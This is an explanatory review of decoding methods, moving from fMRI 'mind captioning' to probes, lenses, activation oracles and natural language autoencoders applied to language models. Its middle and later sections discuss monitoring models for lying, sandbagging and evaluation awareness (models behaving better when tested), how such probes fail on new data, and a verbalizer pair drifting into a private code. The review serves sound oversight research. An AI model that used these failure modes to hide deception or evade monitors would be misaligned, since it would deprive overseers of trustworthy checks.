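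In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tried to reduce the language model's influence by changing how the decoder searches for text. Six people watched 2,180 short, silent videos in an fMRI scanner. Online workers had written 20 captions for each video. The language model DeBERTa converted the captions into lists of numbers, and Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict those numbers from brain activity.

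For a new scan, the decoder first predicts a list of numbers, then searches for a sentence that would produce a similar list. The search begins with a placeholder for an unknown word. In each round, the program blanks out or inserts words in its current candidates, and a second language model, RoBERTa, generates possible ways to fill the gaps based on the words on both sides. DeBERTa converts every new version into numbers, and the program keeps the five versions that best match the prediction, with a small penalty for length. After 100 rounds, the program outputs the best sentence.

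Horikawa ran the search five times for each scan and kept the result that best matched the decoded numbers. Unlike the selection of generated pictures described earlier, this choice depended only on that match and did not use the true caption.

To test the descriptions, Horikawa compared each one with the captions of the correct video and 99 others chosen at random. The description was closest to the correct video's captions about 50% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. The 72 test videos had not appeared in training, and the brain activity for each was averaged over five viewings. Accuracy was almost as high without data from the brain's language areas, which makes it unlikely that the decoder was reading people's silent commentary on what they saw. The participants were native Japanese speakers, and the descriptions were in English.

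The same people later recalled the 72 videos with their eyes closed. For the participants whose imagery was easiest to decode, the recalled video could be identified among 100 candidates nearly 40% of the time, again with activity averaged over five attempts. Horikawa also got intelligible descriptions from single attempts.

A written description told participants which video to recall, and they had practised matching these descriptions to the videos. When Horikawa decoded the period in which they were reading the description, accuracy was lower than during recall for everyone and close to chance for most. This is good evidence that the decoder detected imagery and not thoughts about the words, though the imagery was of a scene that the experimenter had chosen and shown to the person several times.

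### Whether the word order comes from the brain

Horikawa tested whether the descriptions captured who did what to whom, as in "a bird eats a snake", by shuffling the words of each one up to 1,000 times. The shuffled versions still identified videos fairly well, so much of the accuracy came from the words regardless of their order. But they matched the correct captions less distinctly than the originals, even when Horikawa shuffled only the nouns or used the most natural-sounding versions.

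A second test compared the descriptions with the numbers decoded from the brain. The original order matched better than any version with all the words shuffled, and better than nearly all versions with only the nouns shuffled. The search had chosen the original wording to match those numbers, which makes this result less informative.

RoBERTa might also have put whatever words it was given into a sensible order. To test this, Horikawa trained new decoders on numbers from captions whose words had been shuffled. The output was then a jumble of relevant words, so RoBERTa can't have been creating the grammar on its own. The grammar could still come from the training captions. As the image experiments showed, a linear decoder of this type predicts a weighted sum of its training examples, and in the main experiment all of those examples came from well-formed English sentences about real scenes.

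If the decoder recovers "man", "dog" and "bite", guessing that the dog is biting the man will nearly always be right, because web videos seldom show the reverse. Horikawa acknowledges that the study can't distinguish decoded relationships from a bias towards common ones, and calls for tests with controlled, atypical scenes.

### When a list checks free text

Mind captioning needs no candidate videos to write a description, but the 50% accuracy comes from choosing among 100 of them. The language model's writing ability alone can't explain this accuracy, because without a brain recording the model would have no information about which video someone watched and would be right only 1% of the time.

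The test can't show that the details of a description are true. By Wolpaw's formula, 50% accuracy among 100 options corresponds to 2.3 bits, and a perfect score to only 6.6. A sentence about a man in a red shirt throwing a ball to a dog contains much more information than that, and several of its details could be wrong without bringing it closer to the captions of an unrelated video.

As with the reconstructed photographs, recognising the general kind of video could be enough to produce this result. If the videos fell into 60 equally common kinds, a decoder that identified only the kind and then guessed among the videos of that kind would pick the right video from 100 about 49% of the time. The study removed the test videos from training, but not every video resembling them, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle a category it wasn't trained on.

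The 50% figure depends on a language model because it compares sentences using the same kind of numbers that guided the search. Two sentences can have similar numbers even when a person would consider one of them false. Horikawa found, however, that descriptions tended to be closer to the captions that participants had rated as true to what they saw. A more direct test would have people judge each claim in a description separately, including claims about who did what to whom.

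## Classifier probes on the activations of language models

The linear classifiers that separate faces from houses in a brain scan also work on the activations of a language model, where researchers call them probes. A probe uses the activations at one point in the model to predict a label that its designers chose beforehand, such as "noun", "true" or "deceptive". Some researchers propose using probes to monitor models for lying, so it matters whether a probe that scores well detects the property it was trained to predict.

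### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate activation for each token at every layer. To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model and copy the activation h from one layer, often at the last token. For a label with two values, the probe computes

P(label | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the sum of the numbers in h weighted by w, as in a brain classifier, and b shifts the total up or down. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the model itself unchanged.

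A simpler method sets w to the average activation for one label minus the average for the other. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that this method separated true statements from false ones about as accurately as the usual training method.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" gave (1, 2) while "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" gave (−1, −2). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (2, 4), and b can be zero because the two lists are the same distance from zero in opposite directions. If a new statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", also gives (1, 2), its total is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and the probe rates it more than 99.9% likely to be true. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

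The name "classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* by Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained a separate probe at each of many points in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict what a picture showed. The probes' error rate was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

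Later layers can't contain more information about the picture than the picture does, so the improvement must mean that the information became easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. They also found that a network can help a probe without having learned anything. The random layers of a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

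### Random labels as a control

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may reflect what it learned from its own training data. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word type one of 45 labels at random, so every occurrence of "dog" had the same label. A probe can predict these labels correctly only by identifying the word and memorising its label. A permutation test instead shuffles the labels, which leaves no such pattern to memorise.

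Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real ones and call the result selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real labels, but it could also learn nearly all the arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

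The main objection to selectivity is that it penalises probes for memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that the ideal solution to the random task would be a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, and the most common label for any new word. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language involves a lot of it. In their view, researchers who want to know how much information activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can build.

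They then prove that, if no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about English but not about the model. They suggest comparing probes on full activations with probes that receive only the identity of the word. For labelling grammatical relations in eleven languages, the language model BERT's activations gave at most 12% more information than a simple list of numbers for each word.

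Another objection is that the probe may not be the only part that can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained the labels by prompting the language model instead of attaching a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% on random labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that it learned less by itself than ordinary probes did. The model's activations may help with a random task because they identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the labels are to extract.

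Which side is right depends on what the probe is used for. Any probe that works on new data will do for getting correct answers, but a researcher who claims that the model has organised its activations around a label needs to show that most of that organisation was not produced by the probe.

Random labels are most useful when they test a specific alternative explanation for a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same.

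Each probe's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had detected more than position. AUROC also measures a forced choice between one positive and one negative example, so a high value provides as little information about content outside the labels as any other two-way score.

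### When truth goes with something else

Alain and Bengio described inserting probes as a way to ask, "Is there any information about factor ____ present in this part of the model?" Researchers have to choose the factor before they train the probe, and they can choose the wrong one. Like a brain classifier, a probe will use anything that separates the training examples.

In the two-number example, suppose the first number tracks truth and the second tracks how closely people associate the city with the country. The two go together in simple statements, but not in "The city of Tokyo is not in Japan", which is false but mentions a familiar pair. If the activation for this statement is (−1, 2), the probe's total is −2 + 8 = 6, which gives a 99.8% probability that the statement is true. Adding negated statements to the training data would fix this. True statements would then average (1, 0) and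 false ones (−1, 0), so the weights would be (2, 0), and the new probe would give the false statement a 12% probability of being true.

This kind of mistake has occurred with real probes. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes may have detected some other feature that correlated with truth in their training data.

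A probe trained to detect truth may instead have learned how probable a statement's wording is. In LLaMA-2-70B, a large language model, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability for simple statements about cities. When they inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63, because "Japan" is still the model's most likely continuation of a sentence such as "The city of Tokyo is not in". A probe that had learned probability would therefore do well on plain statements and badly on negated ones. To test whether probes had learned truth or probability, they included negated statements in their data, along with nonfactual texts with likely and unlikely endings.

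Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements could depend on the model and the kind of statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe trained on one form would tend to get the other backwards. In the 70B model, the two forms shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes could transfer between different kinds of statement, and concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple facts in a common way. They limited the claim to clear, uncontroversial statements, so it doesn't show that the same direction would mark a lie in a conversation.

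### Deception probes on new data

Lies are harder to collect than false statements, because researchers need examples in which the model says something it would otherwise recognise as false. They usually get these examples by telling the model to lie, so the instruction appears in every deceptive example and in none of the honest ones.

*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on lies about others, such as science. In a small, 1.5-billion-weight model, the probe's AUROC was a perfect 1.0 on every new subject, so it had not just learned about geography. But all the subjects used the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the template instead of deception.

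*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used three datasets with different kinds of deception: answers to factual questions with or without an instruction to lie, deception by characters in role-play, and examples from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
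|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Each probe was essentially perfect on its own dataset, but across all four sizes of Gemma 3, 18 of the 24 results on a different dataset were below 0.58. The role-play probe transferred best, reaching 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two datasets in the 4B model.

A score of 0.147 is worse than guessing, because the probe gave the honest example the higher deception score about 85% of the time. Reversing the probe's answers would make it fairly accurate, but only someone with labelled examples from the new dataset would know to do that.

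In 29% to 41% of the cases where Kumar instructed the model to lie, it gave the correct answer anyway. The probe did equally well on these cases. In the 4B model, its AUROC was 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it hadn't. Kumar notes that the probe may have detected an intention to deceive, or the presence of the instruction. The second explanation is simpler, and this dataset can't rule it out.

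Probes trained without varied styles also did much worse when Kumar had the model write in styles such as a pirate's, falling to chance on the 27B model. Training on four of the styles raised the average AUROC on four others to about 0.98. So the probes could learn to ignore style, but this doesn't show that they had learned to ignore the instruction.

Kumar also concludes that deception isn't a single direction, because probes limited to the activations' first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That component is the direction in which activations vary most, whatever the cause, so there was little reason to expect it to match deception. The linear probes that scored at least 0.998 also use a single direction each, since they reduce each activation to one weighted sum. The transfer failures are better evidence that no one direction covers all three datasets, but they could also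 arise if each probe relied on a different quirk of its training data and missed something the datasets share.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) distinguishes between probes that fail because they use the wrong direction in a model's activations and probes that fail because the model lacks the information. The researchers tested existing deception probes on three new situations, then trained fresh probes on each.

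| New situation | Existing probe | Probe trained on that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained enough information to identify deception in all three cases, and in one of them the existing probe found most of the deception. On sandbagging, the probe did only a little better than guessing. Training a new probe fixes this if researchers have labelled examples of the new kind of deception, but someone checking a model for a kind nobody has yet identified will not have those examples.

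### Being tested, or looking like a test

Researchers also use probes to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better under test than in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averaged activations separately for testing and deployment contexts and used the difference between the two averages as the probe. The researchers compared this probe with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. According to Devbunova's later account, the probes generalised to datasets left out of training.

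But test questions usually look different from ordinary requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and everyday chat messages of similar length. She then had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without suggesting that anyone was running a test. She trained a second, "paired" probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation".

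| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe wasn't responding to formality.

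The paired probe's results look much better, but they come from new examples of the same four kinds of prompt. The conversational test items were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and an opening line on its own may give no sign that it belongs to a test. A probe that identifies all of them may have learned only to recognize lines from that benchmark. It would have to succeed on prompts from a fifth source to show that it had learned to recognize evaluation.

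Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reduced the problem in training by using 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair indicated a real user and the other an evaluation. The resulting probes transferred to new data, separating ordinary conversations from MASK questions in all six models they tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. However, the conversations and questions still differed in format and topic, so the probes may have been responding partly to those differences.

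They also checked whether the probe's score predicted when a model would mention being tested. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model. It could not have been very high, because mentions were so rare. If 6% of answers contain one, even a perfect probe can reach only about 0.41. At 0.17%, the lowest rate among the six models, the maximum is about 0.07. But in four of the models the correlation was also no higher than the baseline from random directions, so the probe gave no sign of predicting mentions there.

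*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* replaced these indirect labels with one the model produces itself. The researchers trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. They tested ten probes built on the model as it was before this training. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.794 on everyday conversations but only about 0.5 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness.

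One of the other probes scored 0.931 on the BBH benchmark, but that score alone doesn't show that the probe succeeded. Every BBH prompt in the test began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

### Adding or removing the direction

To test whether a language model uses what a probe has found, researchers can change the activation and observe what happens to the output. The weights w define a direction, and researchers can push an activation h along it or remove it:

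add: h′ = h + αw

remove: h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

Here α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. The model then continues computing from h′ instead of h. If w represents truth and the model uses it, adding w should make the model treat false statements as true.

To find which activations affected a model's answer, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether the statement was true. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt that said "Toronto" instead, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Some of the most influential activations were at the end of the statement, including the full stop, where the model could have combined the city and the country. They then changed activations along the truth direction, which caused models to treat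 false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions calculated from differences between averages had more effect than those from other kinds of probe.

The evaluation direction also passed a test of this kind. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the model added § to 14.8% of its answers in everyday conversations. Pushing its activations towards "evaluation" raised this to 37.5%, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.9%. Both changes were in the predicted direction, so it is less likely that the pushes merely disrupted the model. Heidari and colleagues got similar results with a direction built from the same 16 pairs of prompts. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised scores for mentioning a test by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but the effect varied between models, and one model returned empty answers at some settings.

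These results go beyond decodability by showing that changing activations along the probe's direction changes what the model does, but the direction may still be misnamed. In the two-number example, the probe trained only on plain statements had the weights (2, 4), and most of its score came from familiar pairs of names. Suppose the model answers "true" whenever the first number is positive. Adding (2, 4) to the false statement's activation, (−1, −2), gives (1, 2), so the model now answers "true". The probe passes this causal test because its direction partly represents truth, yet it still labels "Tokyo is not in Japan" as true.

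The model trained to add § showed the same difference between steering and reading. Steering along one direction could raise the rate at which it added the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5% or lower it to 0.9%, but the same direction predicted which everyday conversations would get the symbol no better than chance (AUROC 0.477). The researchers read from one layer and steered at six, which may explain part of the difference. A direction can also influence a behaviour without accounting for much of its natural variation.

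Researchers also need to label the behaviour they measure correctly. This model's use of § correlated with cues that the original model had recognised as signs of a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with suspicion about the intent behind a request (−0.09). In everyday conversations, telling the model that it was in deployment reduced the symbol's rate only to 7.6%, while telling it that this was not an evaluation reduced the rate to 0.2%. A direction that controls the symbol may therefore represent something closer to a prompt's resemblance to an exam question than to a suspicion that someone is checking the model's behaviour.

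Changing a model's behavior by pushing its activations along a probe's direction doesn't show that the probe found every way the model represents the labeled concept. A model could represent deception in several ways, and removing the one the probe found would leave the others. So a model that behaves normally after researchers remove a direction may still have been using that direction, along with another that can substitute for it.

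### Clean recordings and doubtful labels

Most of the difficulties with brain recordings don't arise with language models. Kay and colleagues had to average recordings from repeated viewings of each photograph to get their best accuracy. A language model gives the same activations every time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no noise to average out. Researchers can also easily generate thousands of examples, change one word in a text and measure exactly how the activations change.

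This makes a good score much less likely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Kumar's 27B probe on instructed lies ran from 0.999 to 1.000. But the interval applies only to examples from that dataset, and the same probe scored 0.147 on MASK. Collecting ten times as many instructed lies would have narrowed the interval without revealing that the probe fails on MASK.

More precise recordings can make mislabelling easier. Noise in fMRI hides many small differences between two sets of pictures, whereas a probe on a language model can pick up almost any consistent difference between two sets of prompts, including an opening word or the layout of a question. Researchers can test whether a probe is responding to one of these differences by varying it separately, as Devbunova did with format, but they can only test the differences they think of.

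The label is also harder to check in one respect. Researchers can ask a person in a scanner what they were thinking about, and in most experiments they have little reason to doubt the answer. A deception probe is meant for cases where the model's own account can't be trusted. Kumar notes that all existing benchmarks for these probes, including his own, instruct the model to deceive, so it is unknown how well the probes would detect a model that lied without being told to.

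## Decoders that describe a model's activations in free text

A probe returns only the labels its designers trained it on, so it can't reveal something nobody thought to look for. Other tools read a model's activations without such labels. The simplest tools rank words from the model's vocabulary, and newer ones write sentences about what an activation represents.

### Reading out words and phrases

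The logit lens, which a researcher known as nostalgebraist described in 2020, reuses a step that every language model performs. To choose its next token, the model compares its final activation with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer. A newer version, the J-lens, first adjusts for what the later layers usually do to an activation:

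score of token w = u_w · N(J h)

Here h is the activation, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final layer, N rescales the result, and u_w is the token's list of numbers. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

Both lenses are closed-set decoders with a very long list of tokens. The list includes most common words, but many concepts take more than one token to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Before answering "event horizon", the model should work out that the object is a black hole. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but it has no entry for "black hole", so its output couldn't distinguish that concept from "black coffee".

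Concept Lens builds a new list of candidate phrases for each activation. It takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original prompt. It runs each phrase through the model inside a fixed sentence and calculates a list of numbers for the phrase from the resulting activations. It then ranks the phrases alongside the whole vocabulary by how well they match the original activation.

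Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a phrase without stating it. They counted a prompt as a success if the phrase reached the top ten at any of a range of middle layers. The table shows results with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers. Coverage is how often the method proposed the right phrase. The next column shows how often the phrase reached the top ten when the researchers themselves added it to the candidates.

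| Model | Coverage | Top ten, phrase supplied | Product of the two | Top ten, phrase not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 95.9% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 90.6% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 90.5% | 59.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 90.6% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 81.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |

The last two columns are within four points of each other for every model, so multiplying coverage by accuracy on the list gives a good estimate of open accuracy here. Most failures happened because the method never proposed the right phrase. A bank of 38,400 concepts prepared in advance did worse, covering only 25.7% of the targets.

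The model sees the prompt when it proposes phrases, so it could guess the right one from the text alone. But the ranking does depend on the activation, because when the researchers kept the candidates fixed and substituted the activation from a different prompt, the ranking shifted towards that prompt's phrase. When they edited activations to replace one concept with another, the answer that went with the new concept entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out in 16% to 59% of trials, compared with less than 2% for random edits. Some of the decoder's misses may not be mistakes, because a prompt can imply a concept that the model never represents.

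### Asking a second model about an activation

An activation oracle can answer in sentences because it is a language model itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target, the model they want to inspect. They give the copy a question preceded by a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. As the copy processes each placeholder, they add an activation v from the target to the copy's own activation h at that position:

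h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The symbol ‖h‖ means the length of h, so the formula rescales v to that length and adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), rescaling v gives (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The copy then processes the rest of the question and writes an answer.

Without training, a model does little better than chance at answering yes-or-no questions in this way. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target had a system prompt, an instruction that sets its role or style, and the oracle had to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive or a statement was true. In the rest, it had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The last task needs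 no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

The researchers then tested the oracles on tasks unlike any of these. Some targets were models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it, as in the secret-word tests described earlier. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's reply, and the oracle had no list of possible words. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For models with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

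A decoder that names a concealed word in one case out of five, without choosing from a list, is doing open-ended decoding. But its other four answers are wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle, which was not trained to express uncertainty, often answers even when it has little information.

### Answering without the activations

An oracle's answer can be correct without revealing anything new about the target. Suppose the target processes the words "United States" and the oracle, asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have represented the dollar, or the oracle may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activations and supplied "dollar" from its own training.

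Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined whether existing tests can distinguish these explanations. They studied two methods that use a verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions about system prompts and gives it the activations for every token at one layer. Patchscopes uses a model without this training and gives it a single activation.

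The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Method | What it received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The original text | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | Activations for every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 38% | 27% |

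On average, the text-only baseline matched LIT on Llama 3 and beat both verbalizers on Ministral. LIT did better than the baseline on some kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% on Llama 3). But the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model and had learned the same facts, so a correct answer could have come from either one.

The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. When an ordinary copy of Llama 3 received only this reconstructed text, it again averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore answer these questions by recovering the input text from the activations, although this doesn't prove that LIT does so.

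### When the two models have learned different facts

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of fictional people, which the verbalizer never received. They then gave the target model a text containing one of the names and asked the verbalizer about that person's country, favourite food and other attributes. In one version of the biographies, the attributes fitted the names, so a person with a Brazilian-sounding name probably came from Brazil. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows accuracy on the country question for Llama 3.

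| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% score depended on stereotypes about names, as the test with shuffled biographies showed. Given activations from a target model trained on those biographies, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up names and attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes.

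The researchers also reversed the arrangement, using an ordinary Llama 3 as the target and training the verbalizer on the made-up biographies. The target had never learned these facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. But LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

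The failures in the first arrangement may have another explanation. A model that has just processed a name may not yet represent that person's favourite food, and may retrieve it only when a question requires it. In that case, no decoder could find the food in those activations.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with oracles that had never trained on the biographies. On three open models, their more varied training raised accuracy to about 14%, from about 5% for untrained copies. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35% and varied little with the mix of training data. The attributes couldn't be guessed from the names, so these scores are evidence that an oracle can sometimes recover facts that only the target has learned. A stronger test would compare them with the trained oracle's scores on a target that hadn't learned the biographies, because training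 might also make an oracle better at guessing popular foods and sports. On the open models, the oracles still missed most of the information, since the targets themselves answered open-ended questions about the people with over 80% accuracy.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

The questions that train an oracle to report things like tone or sentiment need known answers, which limits them to properties that researchers can label. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models to work together at the AI company Anthropic. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor then receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training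 reduces the average squared error,

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations differ from the average by a mean squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Returning the average every time would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

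Both models begin as copies of the target, but a copy that has never received activations as input writes nonsense about them. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, following instructions to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then gave the verbalizer higher rewards for descriptions that led to closer reconstructions and penalized it for drifting away from readable language, which raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

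Training measured only reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately checked whether the descriptions had become more informative. They used five tests in which they could anticipate some of what an activation should contain. Scores improved over training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores therefore show progress during training, but they can't show that a description goes beyond the text. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier tests.

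### Why good reconstruction allows false sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims in NLA descriptions against the text that the target had processed. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than names or quotations, and most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

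The training objective explains how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for Korean history and one for royalty, and a passage about the Korean court gives (1, 1). The reconstructor turns the sentence "The text concerns Korean history" into (1, 0), which has a squared error of 1. If the verbalizer adds "It mentions King Jungjong", the reconstructor produces (1, 0.8), and the error falls to 0.04. Training rewards the second sentence for improving the reconstruction, even if the passage never mentions that king.

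On average, removing false claims from a description damaged the reconstruction less than removing true ones, and removing false claims unrelated to the subject did the least damage. But the effect was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

A description can also lead to a good reconstruction without making sense to a reader. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed something like a private code. The finished NLAs show little sign of this. Paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

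Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account of the method, points out that readers can catch an invented quotation by looking at the original text. Readers can't use the text to check a claim that the model suspects a trick or is planning a rhyme, so Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes and look for confirmation from other methods before fully trusting them.

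### Discoveries confirmed by other methods

The most convincing of these confirmations concerns a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same early signs in four other transcripts, each involving a different language, while references to unrelated foreign languages stayed near zero.

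This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Nobody had given the verbalizer a list of languages or asked it whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question, because a question can suggest a plausible answer to the oracle.

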